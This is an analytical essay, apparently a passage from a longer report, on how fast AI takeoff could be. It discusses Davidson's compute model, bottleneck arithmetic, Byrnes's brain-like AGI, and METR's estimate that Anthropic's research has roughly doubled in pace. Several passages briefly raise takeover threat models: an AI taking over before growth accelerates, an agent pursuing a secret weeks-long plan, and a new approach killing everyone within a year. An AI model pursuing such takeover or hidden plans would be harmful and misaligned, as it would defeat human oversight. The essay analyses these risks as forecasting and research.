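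The distance between these milestones is a ratio of effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that training AI able to do all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them, and he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

The length of takeoff is roughly this distance divided by the speed at which developers cover it. Davidson estimated that human investment alone would multiply effective compute by about three each year, so an increase of four factors of ten would take about eight years. A more careful treatment of investment raised this to about 12 years, and including AI's help with research and the economy lowered it to about five. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth taking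 less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5.

Davidson also considered what would happen if the last tasks needed long-horizon training. If a model could learn the first 20% of tasks with an effective horizon of ten seconds but needed a horizon of a month for the rest, the difference in horizon alone would be about 5.4 orders of magnitude. At half an order of magnitude a year, crossing that gap would take almost 11 years instead of eight, before counting any help from AI.

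Whether a wider gap delays full automation depends on what widens it. If long-horizon training makes the last tasks harder to automate, takeoff ends later. If the gap is wider because the first 20% of tasks turn out to be easier than expected, takeoff starts earlier, and in Davidson's model it also ends earlier, because the weaker AI has more time to speed up research. Takeoff is longer in both cases, so its length alone is little evidence of when AI will be able to do everything.

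The model leaves out data and training environments, which may be especially scarce for long tasks, and it assumes that organisations adopt new AI without delay. Davidson allowed for such frictions by lengthening takeoff by about 30% in general, but he also gave more weight to the possibility of a sudden jump in ability. His own median estimate for takeoff remained three years, with a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

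### What newer models add

In Davidson's model, effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead follow several feedback loops separately. They ask when better AI would speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating, even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. The loop can weaken if experiments, data, computation for running AI, or people with good research judgement become scarce.

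They also expect "growth spurts". Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient reduces the total computation by a factor of just under two (first row of the table above). Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. An algorithm may also be close to its limit. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at best double its speed.

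Another addition is to distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow ones probably cover a lot of easily checked work, such as optimising code. If they improved very fast while broad abilities improved slowly, which is possible, AI might take many years to go from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks even as AI research advanced quickly.

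Using rough values from existing data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point recently raised it by about 9%, based on a fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. They think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but they expect the effect of each point to be growing. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call these numbers a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

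### Where the bottleneck formula goes wrong

The formula takes f as a fixed share of the hours the work used to take, but it is easy to use the share of tasks by mistake. If AI does 80% of the tasks but those tasks took only 60% of the hours, the speed-up is 2.5, not 4.8. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. The share of hours also changes as people adapt. Jobs shift toward whatever AI can't yet do, and that work may grow.

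People can also reorganise a project around what AI does well. A researcher with one assistant has to choose carefully which of ten ideas to try, but with cheap agents she can try all ten on a small scale and skip most of the deliberation. If that cuts the people's share from 20% to 10%, the speed-up rises from 4.8 to 9.2.

In Davidson's model, a large amount of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. If AI automates a share x of the tasks and people move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of at least 1 / (1 − x), which is what the bottleneck formula gives when AI takes no time. With unlimited AI labour, Davidson's best guess for the upper limit is the cube of that number. Automating 50% of the tasks would then multiply output by 2 to 8, and automating 75% would multiply it by 4 to 64. Davidson says the evidence for the cube is weak, but the range shows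 how much the result depends on whether extra work of one kind can replace missing work of another.

The scarcer computing power is, the less a lag in long-horizon agency matters to the speed of takeoff, because projects spend more of their time waiting for experiments. Writing the code for a training run faster doesn't shorten the run itself. Suppose that 50% of a project's time goes to tasks AI can do, 20% to human planning and checking, and 30% to waiting for experiments. If AI does its tasks 100 times as fast, the whole project goes 2.0 times as fast. If AI also took over the human part at the same speed, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast. Without the wait for experiments, the same change would raise the speed-up from 3.4 to 100.

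Over several years, however, computing power increases substantially. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would make it about 11 times as large after two years. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. A calculation that holds computing power fixed may be reasonable for a few months, but it will underestimate progress during a takeoff as long as the one Davidson expects.

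### The same date for AGI, but different speeds afterwards

Much of the world's research needs laboratories and factories as well as thought. In the Planned Obsolescence post that proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, Cotra imagines everyone agreeing that AI will be able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. People could still disagree enormously about what would happen in the next few years.

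If the fast view is right, outsiders would see little change in physical technology while AI was improving itself, and then enormous change all at once. They would see physical signs earlier on the slow view, such as unusual factories appearing before AI could fully automate a scientist's work.

The bottleneck formula shows how people can agree on the date and still differ this much. AI that does all the thinking in battery research instantly can only double the pace if physical experiments take up half the time, but can multiply it by 100 if they take up 1%. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no extra machines or equipment would raise world output about sixfold, but would speed up research on computer hardware about a hundredfold.

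Cotra thinks this disagreement explains much of the dispute about how dangerous AI is. On the fast view, a six-month lead in AI may give a country weapons centuries ahead of its rivals', but if takeoff is slow, the advantage is only modest. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan…*, an interview summary from 80,000 Hours (2026), she gives a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. She notes that many people who no longer much care when AGI arrives still expect the next 25 years to resemble the last 25.

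She also warns that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a weaker system in mind, which makes the takeoff they predict look longer. If they call a system AGI when it can only do one-hour tasks, they will count all the years until long-horizon agency as part of takeoff, while someone with a stricter definition will count those years as coming before it.

### Does deployment set a speed limit?

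Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects the effects of AI to spread gradually over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 discussion with Cotra, he argued that AI has to learn to handle unusual situations by doing real tasks in organisations. That takes time, and people are reluctant to let an unfinished system practise on them when its mistakes are expensive. A research tool that writes a poor report wastes a few minutes, but a shopping agent can spend its user's money on the wrong thing.

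Self-driving cars are the standard example. *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo's cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night when they crowded into a parking lot reserved for idling. A developer would probably not have thought to include that in a simulation. Narayanan calls the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably the "capability-reliability gap". According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), he has since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy.

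Cotra replied that the gap may come from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from a few examples. If AI matched humans at those, developers might not need to collect huge amounts of experience for every job. She thought companies hoped that after ten million attempts at video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, rather than ten million, to become a lawyer. In that case, deployment would still limit the speed of takeoff, but much less.

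Narayanan said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. More than a year later, in August 2026, Cotra knew of no AI that had organised even a child's birthday party. That supports Narayanan's view for work that involves many other people. But agents have made rapid progress on software, where they can learn from tests without waiting for customers, so any speed limit must vary a great deal between fields.

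AI research may be a field with a high limit, because AI companies can use their own systems on their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, though not yet all of it. Cotra worries that companies will concentrate on AI research and put little effort into products such as personal assistants, which would be much easier to build later. Takeoff would then look slow to the outside world until shortly before it looked fast. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he believes much of the learning has to come from deployment. He said he would change his mind substantially if company records showed AI leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.

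### What people could do with a long middle period

If people remain necessary for several years after AI becomes very useful, society has more time to adjust. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the cost of economic change rises with its speed, because workers need time to change jobs, and lawmakers and regulators need time to catch up. They also note that when progress is very fast, a small technical lead can give one company or country far more capable AI than its rivals. A slower takeoff gives those rivals more time to respond.

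Failures might also show up while they are still small. Cotra hopes that AI will keep needing a lot of data for each new job, because serious harms would then appear first in milder forms and people would have many chances to correct them. Narayanan compares this to building up an immune system. If weak AI systems spread widely, defenders can practise on them before stronger ones arrive.

In the middle period, AI would also be able to do a great deal of safety research while still depending on people for direction. An agent that loses track of its work after a day is presumably also bad at carrying out a secret plan that takes weeks. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview with Cotra, all the leading AI companies say their safety plan for superintelligence is essentially to use such AI. Once it begins to automate AI research, they would shift a substantial part of its labour from making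 AI more powerful to protecting against the dangers.

A slow takeoff does not in itself make a company put a larger share of its research into safety. Suppose a company spends 5% of its research effort on safety, and AI makes all its research 4.8 times as fast. Safety work speeds up, but so does the development of the systems it is supposed to make safe. For safety work to get ahead, the company has to raise its share above 5%, just when each additional hour of AI labour would be most valuable for competing with rivals.

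Governments may not use the extra time well either. Narayanan says the world is in a terrible position on pandemics even without AI, and hopes AI will make policymakers less complacent. He takes the backlash against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill he considers relatively weak, as a reason to avoid heavy-handed measures against speculative risks. The backlash also suggests that governments might pass little regulation even with a few extra years.

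The lag that provides extra time would also delay some warnings. If a kind of failure requires an agent to pursue a goal for weeks, it can't appear in agents that lose track after a day. Economic statistics may not give early warning either. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that AI could take over before economic growth accelerates. Cotra and Narayanan both want AI companies to disclose more about how they use their own systems, which would show whether people at those companies still determined how fast work progressed.

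## How a lag could make takeoff more sudden

The bottleneck formula that suggests a lag would slow takeoff also predicts a jump in research speed when the lag ends. When AI does 95% of the work at 100 times human speed, research goes 16.8 times as fast as it would without AI. If AI then takes over the last 5%, research goes 100 times as fast. Automating that last 5% multiplies the pace by almost six, which is more than the 4.8 times gained from automating the first 80%.

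### Waiting makes the last step larger

During a lag, AI keeps getting faster at the work it already does, but people hardly notice as long as they still have to do 5% of the work themselves.

| Speed of AI relative to people | Speed-up if AI does 95% | Speed-up if AI does everything | Size of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 10 | 1.45 times |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 100 | 5.95 times |
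| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 1,000 | 51 times |

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo predicts that AI will far outclass people at tasks a hundredth as long as those it has just mastered, which is a reason to expect a lot of this hidden progress. When AI masters tasks that take a person a working month, the shorter tasks are those that take about 100 minutes. Ngo guesses that the length of tasks AI can do grows tenfold every 1.5 years, so AI would have matched experts on 100-minute tasks three years earlier and kept improving at them since.

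He also extends his scale of task lengths to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t, and by superintelligence he typically means an AI that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. If an AI had for years been better than everyone at short tasks, it might rank high on the group scale as soon as it could stay on course for a month, because its owner could run many copies.

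A lag can therefore both delay takeoff and make it steeper. Suppose AI works at 10 times human speed in the first year, 100 times in the second and 1,000 times in the third. In one case, AI can do all the work from the start. In the other, people have to do 5% of it for the first two years. The table shows each year's progress in years of research at the human pace.

| Year | Without a lag | With a two-year lag |
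|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without the lag, a century's worth of progress is complete late in the second year. With it, this happens about nine weeks later, four weeks into the third year. But the last 76 years' worth of progress then happens in those four weeks, instead of over nine months. This comparison too depends on the choice of milestones, since both takeoffs last just under 11 months when counted from ten years' worth of progress. The nine-week delay would probably be longer in practice, because slower research would also slow the improvement of AI itself.

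All of this assumes that long-horizon agency is the only ability AI lacks. If AI lacks two abilities, and each accounts for half of the work people still do, gaining one raises the speed-up from 16.8 to just 28.8. The assumption looks doubtful for today's models. In METR's tests, they did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, even though that task is short.

A lag could also make takeoff more sudden if the missing ability arrives all at once. In a 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman*, Patel asked Schulman whether moving from hour-long tasks to week-long and then month-long ones would take ten times as much computation at each step, or whether models would at some point jump straight to tasks that take years. Schulman was a co-founder of OpenAI and, as *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* notes, then led the post-training of its current models,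 the stage that turns a pretrained model into a usable product. He expected longer tasks to need more intelligence and to cost more to train. But he doubted that the costs would follow a clean scaling law, and thought it possible that there would be "phase transitions" after which a model could handle much longer tasks.

### Byrnes's different kind of AI

Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff for another reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never carry out a very large project alone, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue. He thinks someone will discover a kind of AI that can, probably in 5 to 25 years. *Foom & Doom 2* describes this "brain-like AGI" as using the algorithmic tricks that let humans invent science and complete big projects. It would learn by reinforcement rather than by imitating text, and it would not be a copy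 of anyone's brain.

Byrnes guesses that once such a system does anything impressive that language models can't, it will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with the AI 2027 scenario, in which language models need millions of person-years of research to make the same progress. He expects the change to take at most two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run might pass both points within a week.

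He also expects the new AI to need very little computation. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train and run a human-level system, using a thousandth of the computation developers used to train language models in 2022. Training from scratch to adult level might take a couple of weeks on about ten data-centre chips.

Byrnes's main argument is that language models became useful early because they could copy what people had already written, while a system that has to learn for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games, gets no such head start. He thinks anything that could stop such a system from going beyond human understanding would also have stopped it from reaching human understanding. Most of the difficult research would then be over before the system looked relevant to AGI.

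He also challenges people who expect a smooth takeoff to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive things, yet keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. The obstacle can't be the number of neurons, the speed or the ability to make copies, because developers could increase all of these quickly. If they got stuck on a detail, he thinks they could look for the brain's solution in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

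Byrnes therefore thinks takeoff could be fast even if AI did nothing to improve itself. Bostrom's rule of thumb is that the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort people and machines put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Many forecasters who expect language models to take off quickly think the difficulty will rise, but AI's own research will make the effort rise faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once someone finds the right approach.

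This argument differs somewhat from the last-bottleneck argument, in which AI spends years becoming superhuman at short tasks and then gains the one ability it lacks. Byrnes's system would start with none of a language model's skills, but it could use the hardware built up during the wait. If the supply of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as in the estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world would have about 390 times as many chips after five years.

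### Ruthenis and Patel on what follows the breakthrough

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis expects language models to be useful and widespread tools by the 2030s, but no more than tools. He thinks someone will then find a different approach, which might be only a slight change to current designs, and that by default everyone will die less than a year later. In March 2025, he roughly guessed that the missing insights would take 5 to 15 years to find.

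The post gives no calculation for the one-year figure. A commenter tested it against the arrival of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found that the transformer had changed the rate of progress at predicting text by less than a factor of two compared with the best earlier design. An invention that brought about a takeover within a year, after eight years of little progress, would have to change the rate by about a factor of eight. One precedent can't rule that out, but it suggests that even a very important invention may change the rate of progress without causing a jump.

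The wait itself could also be short. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a years have passed since the last great discovery, the chance of another within x years is

x / (a + x).

Nine years after the transformer, this rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important discovery within the next nine years and a 25% chance within three. The rule is weak evidence for any date because it is based on a single interval. The post's more useful point is that a new method could make an impact in less than the five years that passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Developers spent most of those years scaling up, and a new method could use the data centres they have since built.

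Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". He expects AGI to be copied and merged, and to spread through the economy very quickly. A company that hires a person takes a risk on someone it barely knows and has to wait while they learn the job. It could instead start another copy of an AI it already trusted, which could read all the company's messages and documents within minutes.

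He also notes that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, while all copies of a model are about equally capable. Comparing a model with the median worker therefore overestimates what it can contribute today. For the same reason, he thinks the effects could be "quite explosive" once models match the best people. Even so, he does not expect the breakthrough itself to be sudden.

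### Weak versions first

He thinks continual learning will develop the way learning from context has. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and developers are still improving this ability. He expected some company to release a feature called continual learning in 2026, and thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Rivals would see how the first version worked, copy it and improve on it slightly. The returns from experience would also shrink, since the thousandth AI consultant would still learn a lot on the job but the millionth might see little that was new.

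In that case, AI would take over the last 5% of the work in stages. If people's share halved every six months, it would fall from 5% to 2.5%, then 1.25% and 0.63%. With AI working at 100 times human speed, the overall speed-up would rise from 16.8 times to 29, then 45 and 62. At a fixed AI speed, each halving can at most double the pace, so the speed of takeoff depends on how quickly the halvings follow one another.

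Greenblatt makes a similar reply to Byrnes in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that before developers complete a powerful new kind of AI, they will have a worse version, which they will probably combine with language models. Byrnes believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, but Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core would make the research quick. One could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet getting to today's systems took many years. He also thinks the brain is probably much more complex than a language model.

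Another participant added that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements. Byrnes answered that a system with only some of them could still do nothing beyond what language models can do. A third commenter compared this to copying a steam engine piece by piece. The engine's inventors started from cruder machines that worked, but a copy may not run until the last piece is in place. This is a good objection to the argument from evolution, but it applies only if researchers copy the brain rather than build up to it through simpler working systems.

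Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt expects that developers could feed large amounts of human data to an early brain-like system and get useful work from it sooner, at a lower level of ability. Byrnes thinks this would make it no better than a language model. He argues that a person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, and that a reflex to repeat it would hinder her learning. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from imitation, and that language models trained on ordinary code improve at many other tasks.

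### How much computing power the new ability needs

The history of Go can support either side. Byrnes stresses that AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from a skilled player's level to far beyond any human. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that programs went from first beating professionals at chess and Go to beating everyone in only a few years. But Greenblatt points out that programs had already taken many years to climb through the human range in both games.

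He also estimated how much more computation it would take to go from skilled to strongly superhuman performance. In Go, he put a skilled player two standard deviations above the median player, and strongly superhuman play at about 7.5. At AlphaZero's rate of improvement, that difference takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. But for AI in general, he expected a tenfold increase in computation to add only about 1.2 standard deviations once systems are near the best humans, so the same improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000, times as much.

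If chips continued to multiply 3.3-fold a year and algorithms continued to become 3.5 times as efficient each year, developers would gain 30 times as much effective computation in about 17 months, 300 times in 28 months, and 38,000 times in a little over four years. The wait could be much shorter if the first working version ran on a small part of the world's hardware, since developers could start running it on the rest almost immediately. But Greenblatt expects the first version to need a huge cluster of chips. He expects someone to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

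This is also his answer to Byrnes's challenge to name an obstacle. An early system might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. Developers would then have to wait for more chips or better algorithms, and it would take time to find algorithms as efficient as the brain's.

An ability that is expensive to run also has a smaller effect at first. Suppose AI can do the last 5% of the work, but running it costs so much that AI does this part only twice as fast as people. The overall speed-up then rises from 16.8 times to 29 times, and it reaches 83 times only when AI does that part 20 times as fast as people.

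Waiting for experiments can shrink the jump further. If AI does 90% of a project at 100 times human speed, people do 5%, and waiting for experiments takes the other 5%, the speed-up is 9.2. When AI takes over the people's part, the speed-up rises to 16.8, which is less than double. Byrnes would reply that experiments on his kind of AI would be small and need little computation, so researchers could run many at once. Much of their disagreement about speed therefore depends on how much computation the first capable version needs, and neither has direct evidence because that system doesn't exist yet.

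### What each side expects to see beforehand

If Byrnes is right, the new approach would be a niche subject until less than two years before superintelligence. Until then, it would have a few enthusiasts and perhaps some uses in robotics, but it wouldn't help appreciably with intellectual work. Its developers would have little reason to sell it early, because they wouldn't need the revenue to buy chips and could spend their time improving it. Superintelligence would arrive without world output first doubling over four years, unlike in Christiano's slow takeoff.

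Continued progress in language models would not count against his view. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he regrets using the word "plateau". Chess programs keep getting much better every couple of years, yet no one expects them to take over the world. He thinks language models may also keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. This makes his view hard to test with time horizons, though a language model that ran a growing company alone would refute it.

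Ruthenis, too, expected many apparent breakthroughs before the real one. He predicted misleading or selective reports of AI making discoveries on its own, and possibly mass layoffs that companies would regret. The mathematics results of 2026 already fit this prediction poorly.

Greenblatt expects that a weaker version of any new method would appear in large data centres, improve existing products and attract heavy investment. He argues that the money already going into AI is evidence for gradual over sudden takeoff, by about two to one, because only the gradual view predicted such large investment. Someone who had given sudden takeoff a 90% chance would then lower it to about 82%. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 leading data-centre chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful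 AI. He gave about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall progress before AI fully automates AI research. He forecast that takeoff would last six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

Time horizons are more informative about the last-bottleneck argument. They have grown fairly smoothly from minutes to at least 16 hours, without the kind of jump Schulman thought possible. But smooth growth in ability does not guarantee smooth effects. If AI's share of research work rises steadily from 80% to 85%, 90%, 95% and 100%, again at 100 times human speed, the speed-up is 4.8, then 6.3, 9.2, 16.8 and 100. Companies could give some warning by publishing how many hours their researchers still spend on each project. If those hours halved at regular intervals, the pace of research would rise gradually, but if they fell by the same number each quarter, most of the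 acceleration would come in the last quarter.

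## Whether AI research can speed up before agents handle long projects

If people can split a research project into short tasks and hand most of them to AI, the hours they spend on it can fall substantially before any agent can run the project alone. Takeoff might then begin before agents can handle long projects. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and criticized it for, among other things, overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

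### A month-long experiment in pieces

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing near-duplicate documents from a language model's training data improves the model's reasoning. The project would take her a working month, or 167 hours, by hand, not counting time spent waiting for training runs. The hours below are invented, but the proportions are plausible.

| Part of the project | Hours by hand | Splits into pieces of a few hours? |
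|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and designing the experiment | 20 | No |
| Writing the filter and the training code | 60 | Yes |
| Launching and watching the runs | 30 | Yes |
| Analysing the results and drawing charts | 30 | Yes |
| Noticing that the plan is wrong and changing it | 15 | No |
| Deciding what the results mean | 12 | No |

The code is easy to split up because she can describe each piece in a paragraph and test whether it works. An agent that has never seen the rest of the project can still write code to compare two documents, restart a crashed run or plot scores.

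Checking each piece of work can miss a flaw in the plan. Suppose the model trained on filtered data gets a higher score, and every piece of work is free of mistakes and has passed its check. Most of the duplicates the filter removed were news articles and shop pages, so mathematics makes up a larger share of the data than before, which may explain the higher score. The agent that wrote the filter did not have the scores, and the agent that drew the chart had no information about the filter. To find and fix the problem, someone has to connect details from two different weeks, remember what the experiment was for, and order another run that keeps the original mix of subjects.

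In this example, 120 hours of work can be split cleanly into pieces and the other 47 cannot. If agents do the 120 hours of work at 100 times human speed, and the researcher spends ten minutes describing and checking each piece, the time saved depends on how long the pieces are.

| Length of each piece | Number of pieces | Her time on handovers | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 480 | 80 hours | 1.3 |
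| 1 hour | 120 | 20 hours | 2.4 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 5 hours | 3.1 |
| 40 hours | 3 | 30 minutes | 3.4 |

Agents that can handle four hours of work at a time already provide most of the benefit. Lengthening each piece to a week adds less than a tenth to the speed-up, because her own 47 hours now take up nearly all the time. For the speed-up to go much beyond 3.4, AI has to help with the work that can't be split up.

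Faster coding can help with that work indirectly, by giving people more time for it. In a July analysis of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output implies. AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with extra code worth fairly little without other work to go with it. A researcher who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week would then spend about seven hours on it, leaving 33 hours for everything else instead of 20. Alternatively, coding may have sped up less and extra code may be more valuable, so she would have less reason to move her time elsewhere.

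### How far a project can be split

A commenter on Greenblatt's 2026 post about easy-to-check software tasks proposed asking how long each worker needs to stay on a project. If an unlimited supply of people each worked on it for only T hours and then left, what is the smallest T at which they could still finish?

For some very large projects, T may be only a few days. When a team is rewriting an existing program, a newcomer can pick a failing test, see how the original behaves, write a fix and check that nothing else has broken, and the next newcomer can do the same with another test. The commenter thought this explained most of the agents' success on Greenblatt's biggest projects, and that the agents' horizon on such work might be a few days or a week rather than months or a year. A team working this way would make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, and its code would be hard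 to maintain. The commenter saw roughly the same faults in agents' work.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, and said his own harness mostly splits up tasks. He objected to the unlimited supply of labour, because he had in mind agents that cost no more than people would. He suggested limiting the team's total hours to about 100 times what the task would normally take. An AI would then have a one-week horizon in this sense if it had a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each leave after a week. He thought such an AI could speed up AI research a lot, whereas an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. He also expected agents to become especially good at working this way, because they can already absorb a written account of a complicated project far faster than people.

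The commenter accepted that agents with fairly short horizons, perhaps even today's, could have large effects. But in that case AI would mainly speed up work that is easy to split into parts, and people would stay closely involved until later in the process.

It remains uncertain how much of AI research can easily be split up. Greenblatt writes in his post that building infrastructure and making programs more efficient are close to the easy-to-check work at which agents excel, while most research requires either expensive experiments or good judgement about which experiments to run. But he also believes that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could still make a big difference.

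Another commenter suspected that AI mostly speeds up discoveries that were already close. If the next major advance would have come in 2029 without AI, it might come in 2028 instead, but if it would have come in 2035 because it depends on something AI can't yet help with, it might still come in 2034 or 2035. In that case, a measured doubling of the pace of research would be real but might not last.

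### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this is already happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work required about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

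METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how staff used AI, and internal analyses. It also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

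| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
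| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The September estimate appeared in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Zvi notes that it came about six weeks before METR's report. The card is therefore consistent with a doubling but doesn't establish one. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that training of these three models finished between July and October.

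Much of the apparent jump therefore depends on a few recent models that outsiders can't test. The estimate of 1.4 times is also a reason for caution. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for that estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

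METR thinks its estimate could be too high or too low. The true acceleration could be smaller because the index consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be larger, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

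### Was AI the cause?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Spending on AI research has been rising quickly, but it can explain the acceleration only if it has started growing faster than before, or if companies have started using the money much better. If a company triples its computing power every year and its models improve at a steady pace as a result, another tripling should just maintain that pace.

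METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which leaves staff, data, computing power for experiments and new ideas as possible causes of the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez's argument is reasonable, since a single breakthrough would normally give a one-time gain, but a series of breakthroughs could keep the pace high for a year.

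Readers can't check how METR ruled that out. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Some of the removed evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR's staff disagreed about it.

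Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drives the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement gives those conclusions some support because he has seen the evidence, although he works for the company under examination.

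Anthropic's staff report far larger effects. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In the duplicate-document example, the researcher might truthfully report that she codes 100 times as fast with AI, while her project finishes three times as fast.

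A better test would compare the same researchers working with and without AI. METR has said that such an experiment would be extremely informative but is hard to organise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. No one has run one yet, but other estimates suggest that AI's help has grown. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast a few months later. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on overall progress would have been smaller. If METR is right about October, AI's contribution must have increased considerably in between.

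### A speed-up that may or may not feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that each index point currently adds about 9% to research productivity, less than the 15% needed for the feedback from better AI to faster research to sustain itself.

This result is compatible with METR's, because a weak feedback loop can still speed up progress for some time. If ten extra points of progress speed up research enough to bring another six, those six bring another 3.6, and so on, the total approaches 25 points. If each round brought at least as much as the one before, the total would have no limit. A single year of faster progress looks much the same in both cases.

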